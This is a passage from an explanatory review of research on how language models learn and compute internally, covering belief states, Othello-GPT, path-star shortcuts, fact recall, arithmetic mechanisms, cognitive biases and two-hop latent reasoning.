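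Rofin and colleagues could not repeat the training for Gemma 2, a larger Google model with 2 billion parameters, so they removed features one at a time and measured the ratio of each feature's effect on later predictions to its effect on the next one. Features with an extreme ratio in either direction were more often about code or other formal structure. Surprisingly, the features that mostly affected later tokens contributed less than others to a simple forecast of the tokens up to five places ahead. Most of Gemma 2's foresight therefore looks like breadcrumbs, meaning information computed for the next token that also helps predict later ones. This pattern across many features doesn't rule out real planning in particular cases, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line.

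### Beliefs about a hidden state

Gradients can carry information about the future back to an earlier position, and the theory of optimal prediction specifies what information is worth keeping. Suppose a writer is either calm or excited and ends each sentence with a full stop or an exclamation mark. A calm writer uses an exclamation mark 10% of the time, and an excited one 60%. After each sentence, the writer's mood changes with probability 0.2. The reader sees only the punctuation.

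At first the two moods are equally likely. The reader then sees an exclamation mark and can update in three steps:

1. **Weigh each mood by how well it explains the mark.** Calm gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and excited gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.
2. **Allow for a change of mood.** Calm becomes 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.10. Excited becomes 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.25.
3. **Divide by the total, 0.35, so that the probabilities add up to one.** Calm is now about 0.29 and excited about 0.71.

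The probability that the next mark is also an exclamation mark has risen from 0.35 to about 0.46. If a full stop comes instead, the same steps bring the reader back to about 0.48 for calm and 0.52 for excited. In symbols, if η is the row of probabilities and T(x) is the matrix of chances of producing symbol x while moving from one state to another, the new belief is:

η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

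The pair of probabilities is called a belief state, a technical term that doesn't imply the predictor believes things as people do. To predict well, the predictor must know how the writer works and also infer from the text which state the writer is probably in.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep such beliefs. They trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief about the hidden state is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state, and the beliefs of a perfect predictor of this process form a fractal. When the researchers fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle, the mapped activations formed the same fractal. It became clearer as training went on, and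 it still appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent everything to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

A predictor may also need to distinguish beliefs that give the same next-token probabilities. One of Shai and colleagues' examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit is next. After "10", the reader can't tell whether the pattern's fixed 0 or its fixed 1 is next. In both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after "01" and one more digit, the next symbol must be 0, while after "100" it must be 1. A network that merged the two histories would predict the next token just as well but make avoidable errors on the one after.

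The researchers tested this with a process that produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities, but the transformer represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) and poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The full geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the representations from all layers.

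This is good evidence that next-token training can produce a running estimate of something the text never states. But by the tests for a reasoning-like process, it shows only that the estimate is present, not that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues didn't intervene on the beliefs or establish how the network updates them. The objective also doesn't require this form of representation, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the same two-random-digits task without representing the beliefs linearly.

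The processes had only three to five hidden states, whereas ordinary text would have far more possible states than any residual stream has dimensions. A large model would have to compress them, and nobody knows what it would discard. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses more realistic text, which reads naturally but depends on a hidden variable whose behaviour the researchers choose. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in large pretrained models. It reports some candidates but calls the findings preliminary, partly because features can form such a shape without encoding beliefs.

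### The board inside Othello-GPT

In a board game with no hidden information, the belief state is the position on the board. Such games are therefore a convenient way to test whether a network represents the situation behind a sequence. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can change squares far from the new disc.

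In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games that listed only the squares played. The training data included no description of the board, the discs' colours or how discs flip. After training on millions of randomly generated games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. The number of possible games grows so quickly with each move that the network could not have memorised most of the test positions.

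Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes did badly, but probes that were small neural networks got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong. To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activity until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour. The predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. This is strong evidence that the network computes the state of the board and then uses it to choose moves, as a reasoning-like process requires.

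Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg soon found that linear probes work well after all if they look for "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The network predicts moves for both players, so it makes sense to represent the board from the point of view of whoever moves next. Researchers could then edit the network's representation of the board by adding a direction to the residual stream. The finding also shows that a probe can fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong categories.

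The next dispute was about how the network computes the board state. In a 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported that many neurons follow narrow rules. A neuron might respond only when a player has just moved to a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied, and then mark those neighbours as flipped. On this view, the network uses many local rules that together cover most cases, rather than one compact rule for trapping discs that it applies everywhere. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' interventions, since many local rules could compute a board that later layers use. But it gives less reason to expect the network to succeed in unusual positions, where a needed rule may be missing.

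Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter behavioural tests in 2024. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. A model can pass ordinary next-token tests and still fail these. Their main example, a transformer trained on directions for New York taxi rides, nearly always gave legal turns, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced random detours at only 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from almost 100% to about two-thirds. Among Othello models, one trained on random games did well on the stricter tests, but one trained on championship games did badly. Good players visit a much narrower range of positions, so training on their games rewarded learning the full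 board less.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues also found that Othello models tend to confuse boards with the same set of legal next moves. Rofin and colleagues can explain this with their three parts of the gradient. Direct learning helped the network represent squares that affect which moves are legal next, but had no detectable effect on squares that don't matter until later. Pre-caching and circuit sharing still helped with those squares, and circuit sharing apparently contributed more. Probes could therefore recover them better than chance, but less well than the other squares, especially in deeper layers.

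Whether a language model has a world model is probably too coarse a question. Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board that affects its moves, but this representation is least reliable where accuracy helps least in predicting the next token.

### When the correct prefix gives the answer away

The objective can also hinder reasoning. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan showed how in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), using a task called path-star. The model receives a graph in which several separate paths lead out from a central node, along with the end node of one path. It must write the route from the centre to that end.

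For example, a graph might have two paths, 3→8→1→6 and 3→5→9→2, with its connections listed in scrambled order. The task is to get from 3 to 2, so the answer is 3, 5, 9, 2. Only the choice between 8 and 5 is hard, because it requires tracing the path backwards from 2. After that, each node has only one way forward.

In training, the model predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes in front of it. When it has to predict 9, it sees the 5 and can look up what follows 5 in the list. It can do the same for every later node without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. Once the model has learned the cheat, predicting those later nodes gives it no more practice in tracing a path. Only the first step does, and choosing correctly there depends on a chain of lookups that the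 model has had no help in learning.

At test time the model picks a path at random and follows it perfectly. With two paths it is right half the time, and with five, a fifth of the time. Transformers and Mamba, another kind of network, both failed this way on graphs just like those in training. The task isn't too hard for them. The model learned it easily when the researchers reversed the answer, so that it wrote the path from the goal back to the centre, because each step was then a simple lookup. Some models also succeeded when they had to predict the whole answer without seeing any of the correct nodes.

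Path-star shows that training on reasoned text does not always teach the reasoning. As with the murderer's name, one token depends on a chain of inference, and the rest are easy to predict once it is known. Real text is often easier to learn from than path-star, because people write out intermediate steps and the same methods recur in easier problems. But when an author has worked something out in advance and written down only the result, the tokens after it may do little to teach a model how the author got there.

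Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, found an advantage for next-token training in a different comparison. They trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on reasoning problems, some to predict every token and others to predict only the answer. Predicting every token worked better on two kinds of problem, although it seems wasteful to predict a question whose facts are often arbitrary. On a set of true-or-false problems that required chaining facts together, the models that predicted every token learned more slowly but reached 100% accuracy, while the answer-only models levelled off at around 80%. On one-step problems with queries that had not appeared in training, the every-token models reached nearly 100% and the answer-only models about 70%. Neither method did well on two-step problems with unseen queries.

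In another test by Lin and colleagues, models saw simple operations, such as "subtract 2" and "subtract 8", only in pairs, and one pair had a deliberately wrong result. A model could learn the separate operations correctly and treat the wrong pair as an exception, or the exception could distort what it learned about them. Training models to predict every token favoured learning the operations correctly with one exception, and this effect was stronger in deeper networks. The researchers think the unpredictable tokens act as noise, which makes it harder for the network to settle on a fragile solution that fits only the training examples.

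These findings are compatible with the path-star results because Lin and colleagues' extra tokens were in the question, where they couldn't reveal the answer, whereas path-star's extra tokens were part of the answer and revealed the rest of it. The benefit was small or absent in text classification, and it almost disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models.

### Likely answers and unlikely ones

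Training a model to predict the next token may affect how it performs even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. Tom McCoy and colleagues looked for such effects in *Embers of Autoregression*, first released in 2023. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common in text, when the input is likely and, above all, when the correct answer is likely text.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. It provides a clean test because the decoding rule is the same whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. It was also much better at the shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than at rarer shifts that are no harder in principle.

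A program that applied the rule would not behave like this, but GPT-4 may still have had the rule. If its letter-by-letter decoding was unreliable, favoring likely sentences would have corrected many errors and introduced others when the true message was strange. Hussain and colleagues reasonably treat such findings as evidence that a model's abilities are limited, not that they are absent. GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, so the link to next-token prediction is inferred from the pattern of errors, not from a comparison with a model trained differently.

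McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. o1 did much better overall and improved most on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate when the answer was likely text, and it wrote more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

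## Recall and parallel shortcuts

When a language model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", it does something close to what Simon meant by intuition. A familiar cue retrieves a stored answer, with nothing to work out. Simple addition is harder to classify because the network has to combine several stored associations.

### Recalling a fact

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind investigated how Pythia 2.8B, a base model, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. Their results and earlier work by Mor Geva and colleagues suggest three steps:

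1. Early attention layers copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", since neither word identifies the player by itself.
2. Several early MLP layers respond to the combination and add facts about the player to the residual stream at that position. They retrieve many facts at once, because the "Jordan" position can't read the later words that ask for a sport.
3. At "of", later attention layers read the vector at "Jordan" and bring across the part that represents the sport.

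The second step can't just add up what the network associates with each word. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan does. In principle, one neuron per athlete could solve this:

activity = max(0, M + J − 1)

Here M is 1 if the first name is Michael, J is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and each is otherwise 0. The neuron is active only when both names are present. The DeepMind team found a messier computation, spread across several layers, that they could not divide into meaningful intermediate stages. They suspect that few such stages exist, because facts like these are arbitrary. Knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help predict another's, except as evidence of how common each sport is.

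An attribution graph of an 18-layer model at Anthropic gives more direct evidence of parallel routes. In it, the words "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, while the name promotes basketball and counts against football. Suppressing either group of features greatly weakened the answer "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group. An intuition-like process should look like this, with two sets of cues that each support the answer.

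It is harder to say where the fact is stored. Researchers can change a model's answer by editing a few weights, but this doesn't prove that the fact is stored in those weights. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes experiments in which edits in one place changed a fact that tracing had located somewhere else. Edits to a single location can also leave related answers unchanged or alter ones they shouldn't.

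### Familiar names and missing facts

A model can recognise a name without having the requested fact. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break internal activity down into features, to find directions that show whether a model can recall facts about a particular entity, such as an athlete or film. The autoencoders were for a base model, but changing activity along these directions also affected whether the chat version refused to answer. Chat training therefore seems to have reused a distinction that the base model already learned. Changing activity along them also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt.

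Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks something, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name like Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. After they strengthened the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport, in some runs chess. When they asked about Jordan and weakened those features, it sometimes gave answers like "Hypothetical".

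These interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features also did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, so the graph probably captures only part of the mechanism.

Even so, it helps to explain a common kind of hallucination. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, Haiku refused to answer. Without any intervention, it also refused to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Haiku's check on whether it has an answer is itself a shortcut, since it relies partly on how familiar the name is.

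### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is different from recalling a sport because knowing some sums does help with others. Given "36+59=", Haiku estimates the size of the answer and works out its last digit in parallel:

- Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that particular combination, and then to "the sum ends in 5".

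Together, the two paths promote 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The full graph is messier and includes other features of intermediate precision. It contains nothing like carrying the 1, though Haiku's explanation of its answer describes that method.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for either number's last digit suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size did the opposite. When they suppressed the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but a last digit that fits 9 + 9. The 9 + 9 explanation may be too simple, since suppressing the 9 in 59 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would have given 92. Suppressing the feature for "6 and 9" spread the answer over a range of about five numbers. These results are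 good evidence that the two paths are separate and that both contribute to the answer.

There is a mathematical reason for the feature that combines 6 and 9. A simple feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose one had to recognise every pair of digits that adds up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and inactive for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. But both pairs of sums use the same four digits in the same positions, so their totals must match:

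total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, and the feature will be active for a wrong sum. The network therefore needs an intermediate step. For this step, Haiku uses features for particular combinations, like the addition table children memorise.

Haiku also uses the "6 and 9" feature outside written sums. For example, it uses the feature to predict the year in a citation that breaks off after volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 should be from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. In the expression "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but the rest of the expression also activates features that use the 9 to reach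 27.

Haiku's addition therefore only partly fits the definition of an intuition-like process. It uses memorised associations in parallel, but later steps use an intermediate conclusion, "the sum ends in 5", and replacing the feature that represents this conclusion changes the answer as expected. Each path is better described as a very short chain of reasoning-like steps.

### A bag of heuristics

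Other researchers have studied arithmetic in openly available models and given two apparently competing accounts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four base models, including Llama 3 8B, and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a table of memorised sums. Each heuristic is a narrow rule in a single neuron. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly promotes every number in that range. Others might respond because the first number is even or the answer has a particular remainder when divided by some number. No neuron determines the answer alone, but their small contributions add up to favour 158.

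To test this, the researchers found the 200 most important neurons in each of the last 16 layers. They matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule by comparing the sums that activated each neuron with the sums to which each rule applied. If the account is right, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly reduce accuracy on the sums to which that rule applies. It did, but accuracy on those sums fell from 95% by an average of only 29 percentage points, because other rules still supported the answer. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to a sum reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

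The account also predicts uneven performance, since a collection of rules need not cover every case equally well. The researchers found no shortage of rules when Llama made mistakes. The sums it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The researchers also examined copies of Pythia 6.9B saved throughout its training. The heuristics were already the main source of accuracy in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

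A weakness of this evidence is that people chose the categories after looking for patterns they could recognise. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies how models compare quantities with units. It instead defines the possible heuristics from the task itself, then tests whether these heuristics or the correct rule better predict the models' behaviour.

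### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers and found something much more like an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the vector for a number *a* is close to a combination of these terms:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

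The first term is a straight line. Each remaining pair of terms places the number on a circle that repeats every T numbers, as the hours on a clock repeat every 12. Together they form a generalised helix. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the circle for T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position for 5. The circle for T = 100 gives 342 degrees, the position for 95.

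That second circle would be enough if the network were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. The smaller circles separate them better. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same idea in a one-layer transformer trained on clock-like addition. A single circle gives high scores to the correct answer's neighbours as well as the correct answer, so the network uses several circles that turn at different speeds.

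If this "Clock" account is right, a fitted helix should work in place of the model's own vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the helix for the right one. The right answer's logit rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. They also found that attention brings both numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer.

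Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how those layers combine the two angles, which is the crucial step. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix worked less well than a general-purpose summary of the vectors. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be "one method of an ensemble".

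### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts partly agree. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that is active whenever the sum is even a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it part of the T = 2 circle. In both accounts, many partial answers add up to the final one. The accounts differ on whether a common method connects those partial answers. Nikankin and colleagues regard such repeating patterns as only part of the mechanism, and Haiku does have some features that circles can't describe, such as those for sums that begin with particular digits.

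*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far of how the two fit together. The researchers found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to the sum's position on one circle. Removing these 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. Removing just the two neurons for odd and even moved probability to neighbouring numbers, as expected if the smallest circle helps to separate them.

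The same neurons also help Llama answer questions like "what month is six months after August?". Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could move six places round. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the answer tended to become February. Copying activity from questions about months into addition problems produced either the expected sum or a number exactly 100 too high in over 60% of cases. Llama had often computed the right sum even when it gave the wrong month.

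At least for addition in this model, neurons that seem to implement separate rules together carry out a general method. The sum is again an intermediate conclusion, useful for more than one kind of question. This may not extend to all arithmetic, since Nikankin and colleagues found that, across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

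### Human-like errors

Psychologists often study intuition through its mistakes, and researchers have given language models many of the same tests. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested a series of OpenAI models on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Some were semantic illusions, such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" (the ark was Noah's). Others were puzzles like the bat and ball, on which GPT-3 often made the typical human error of answering 10 cents. Larger models made more of these errors until ChatGPT, which mostly answered correctly. It did so even when the researchers kept it from writing out its reasoning, so written steps can't fully explain the improvement.

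Later results have been mixed. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) found that most of the models' wrong answers differed from the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7% of its responses. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found behaviour consistent with them in 18% to 57% of cases. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that the latest commercial models no longer made the classic errors. Those tests are famous, though, so a model may have seen the puzzles and their solutions in training.

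Models still make some errors on less familiar tests. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models made mistakes about word frequency similar to those people make when they use the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. On a logic task that tests for confirmation bias, the models did better than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian.

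In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) compared seven models from four developers on 30 management decisions. Each decision had a neutral version and one with an irrelevant detail meant to bias the answer. As in people, an irrelevant number pulled estimates towards itself in all seven models, by an average of 16% of the answer scale. Framing a choice in terms of losses tends to make people more willing to take risks, but it moved the models' answers in the opposite direction, by 34% of the scale. Longer written reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases. However, the study had only five questions for each bias, and the reasoning was fairly short, averaging at most about 3,400 tokens on any question.

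These studies help predict where models will make mistakes, but they are poor evidence about mechanisms. A model might give a typical human answer because it uses a similar misleading shortcut, or because that answer is common in its training text. Kraishan suggests that the reversed biases may come from preference training that rewards rational-sounding answers. If so, a model could have intuition-like processes even if it doesn't make human-like errors.

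### Whether shortcuts amount to intuition

"Bag of heuristics" could also describe much of human expertise, so it need not be a criticism. Chess masters, for example, are respected for skill that relies on a large store of familiar patterns. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, reliable cues and plenty of practice, also carry over fairly well to a language model. Text about famous athletes provides both. Recognising a researcher's name, however, is a much less reliable cue to whether the model can list that person's papers.

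The word therefore seems fair for recalling Michael Jordan's sport, where researchers have found no intermediate conclusion between the cues and the answer. It fits addition less well, because there the network uses partial results to solve new problems. Human experts probably mix the two as well, like Simon's doctor, who goes from symptoms to diagnosis to treatment.

One of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples shows how hard it can be to separate them. They described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. It chose chest pain, which could help distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. Features for both conditions promoted the answer. The swollen ankles and breathlessness had activated the heart-failure features, but none of the symptoms contributed much to the features for a blockage. The researchers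 could not tell from the graph whether Haiku had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

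## Combining facts without writing the steps down

A two-hop question is easier to study than a diagnosis because its intermediate conclusion is one definite item. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person joins the fact that Dallas is in Texas with the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin, using Texas as the bridge. A model that has to answer immediately can't write "Texas" first, so if it uses the bridge, it must do so inside the network.

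### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, these two groups promote "Austin". The graph also has an arrow directly from Dallas to the features for "Austin". Haiku therefore seems to use a chain through Texas and a shortcut at the same time.

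The researchers tested the chain by inhibiting one group of features at a time. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals, but the features that promote capitals in general hardly changed. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals but left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When they inhibited the features that promote capitals, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. Some of the changes inside the network had to match the graph because of how the researchers held features fixed, so the changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence.

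To replace the bridge, they first ran the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas and found the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku then output "Sacramento", the capital of California. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

This is good evidence of a reasoning-like process. The sentence never mentions Texas, yet Haiku forms a representation of Texas before it answers, and replacing that representation changes the answer to match. It is less clear how Texas and "capital" combine, since each might add support for "Austin" in parallel. The experiment also doesn't show that Haiku can combine facts in new ways, because its training text presumably mentions Dallas, Texas and Austin together very often.

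### Why a correct answer proves little

A model could reach the right answer through a shortcut, like the one from Dallas to Austin, without combining any facts. Suppose someone asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Combining the facts means finding the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But a model might answer "the United States" because Johansson's name often appears near those words, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

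This example comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024). They checked an older set of two-hop questions about celebrities against a large public collection of training text. The celebrity and the answer appeared together at least once for 85% of the questions, and for every question about the capital of a celebrity's country.

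The researchers built a stricter test in three steps:

1. They chose pairs of well-known facts that people rarely combine, such as a person's birth year and the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature.
2. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose starting item and answer appeared in the same document.
3. They asked each model the question again with the key information missing, as in "the year the person was born". If the model still gave the right answer, it could have been guessing, so they didn't count that question.

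Each model was scored only on questions where it knew both facts separately. In some questions, the bridge between the facts was a country, as when asking for the national anthem of the country where a particular university is. Of the best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined the facts in these questions correctly 83% of the time and GPT-4o 85%. When the bridge was a year, the rates were only 7% and 6%.

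Their overall scores were about 8%, but this average is a poor guide to latent reasoning in general because 96% of the 7,232 questions had a year as the bridge and only 166 had a country. The safeguards clearly mattered, since models scored about three times as high on average on a similar set of questions without them. GPT-4o scored 93% on the strict test when it could write out its steps, so it had the knowledge and could combine it in writing.

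Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training text gives them more practice at combining facts about countries. In Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, they also recovered the bridge from the model's internal activity more often when the bridge was a country than when it was a year. This fits the difference in accuracy but doesn't establish its cause.

The researchers couldn't search the training data of the commercial models, but they could search that of OLMo 7B, a base model whose developers published its training text in order, along with copies of the model saved during training. At some point in its training, OLMo knew both facts for 110 two-hop questions that it was unlikely to answer correctly by guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the separate facts first. No training sequence had contained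 both a question's starting item and its answer. The number is small, but the result shows that next-token prediction alone can produce some latent reasoning.

### Made-up facts

Researchers can rule out memorised combinations more firmly by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on chains of facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models the task. The researchers tested the models on the other 243.

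The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them in writing. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure the loss, it was about as high for the right answers as for randomly shuffled ones, so these models gave the right city about the same probability as one picked at random.

The results were better when only one fact was invented. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was Scala. It then had to name the creator of that language, a fact available only from its earlier training. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly. It could recall the second fact only about 65% of the time, so it succeeded on nearly a third of the questions it could reasonably have answered.

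This is strong evidence that a language model can combine facts it has never seen combined. Nadia doesn't exist outside the experiment, so no text could have linked her to Scala's creator, and their only connection is Scala.

Balesni and colleagues also found that models could combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or both were in the prompt. Putting both facts in one training document makes the test less informative, because the model may learn a direct link from Russ to Showing. Putting them in the prompt avoids this problem, and the model doesn't have to recall them.

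Combining even two facts from the prompt is hard for some base models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on one or two trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, followed by statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Choosing at random among the three years would give 33% accuracy. The largest transformers reached only about 50%, and most of their advantage over random choice disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

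Allen-Zhu recommends including such examples early in pretraining, before the model's internal representations have settled. The Llama model that succeeded with facts in the prompt had seen far more text and had gone through post-training, so the comparison can't show which of these explains its success.

### When the bridge comes too late

One explanation for these failures is that the network identifies the bridge too late to use it. A standard transformer runs its layers in order, once per token. Suppose layer 20 stores the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine", and layer 10 stores the fact that he was married to Yoko Ono. When the network has to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it will identify Lennon only after passing the layer that could supply Ono. Writing "John Lennon" avoids this problem because the name then enters the network at the first layer.

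In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in six open models. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal vector into an unrelated prompt that lists names with short descriptions. If the model continues with "John Lennon" and a description of him, the vector probably represents Lennon. When the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared around layer 8 on average, at the last word of its description ("Imagine", in this example). The answer appeared at the end of the question around layer 17.

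The researchers then tried "back-patching" on questions that the models had answered wrongly despite knowing both facts. They took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the computation continue from there, so that the network could use a late result in layers it had already passed. For up to 66% of these questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

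That figure shows that the models often had what they needed to answer correctly, but the method isn't a practical fix, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any of them worked. Their other evidence is more mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average in wrong answers than in right ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

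Balesni and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. If facts were spread randomly through the layers, about half of all pairs would happen to be in the right order, so layer order alone shouldn't reduce accuracy to chance. They also forced the right order by training the first facts only into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts only into higher ones, but the model still couldn't combine them.

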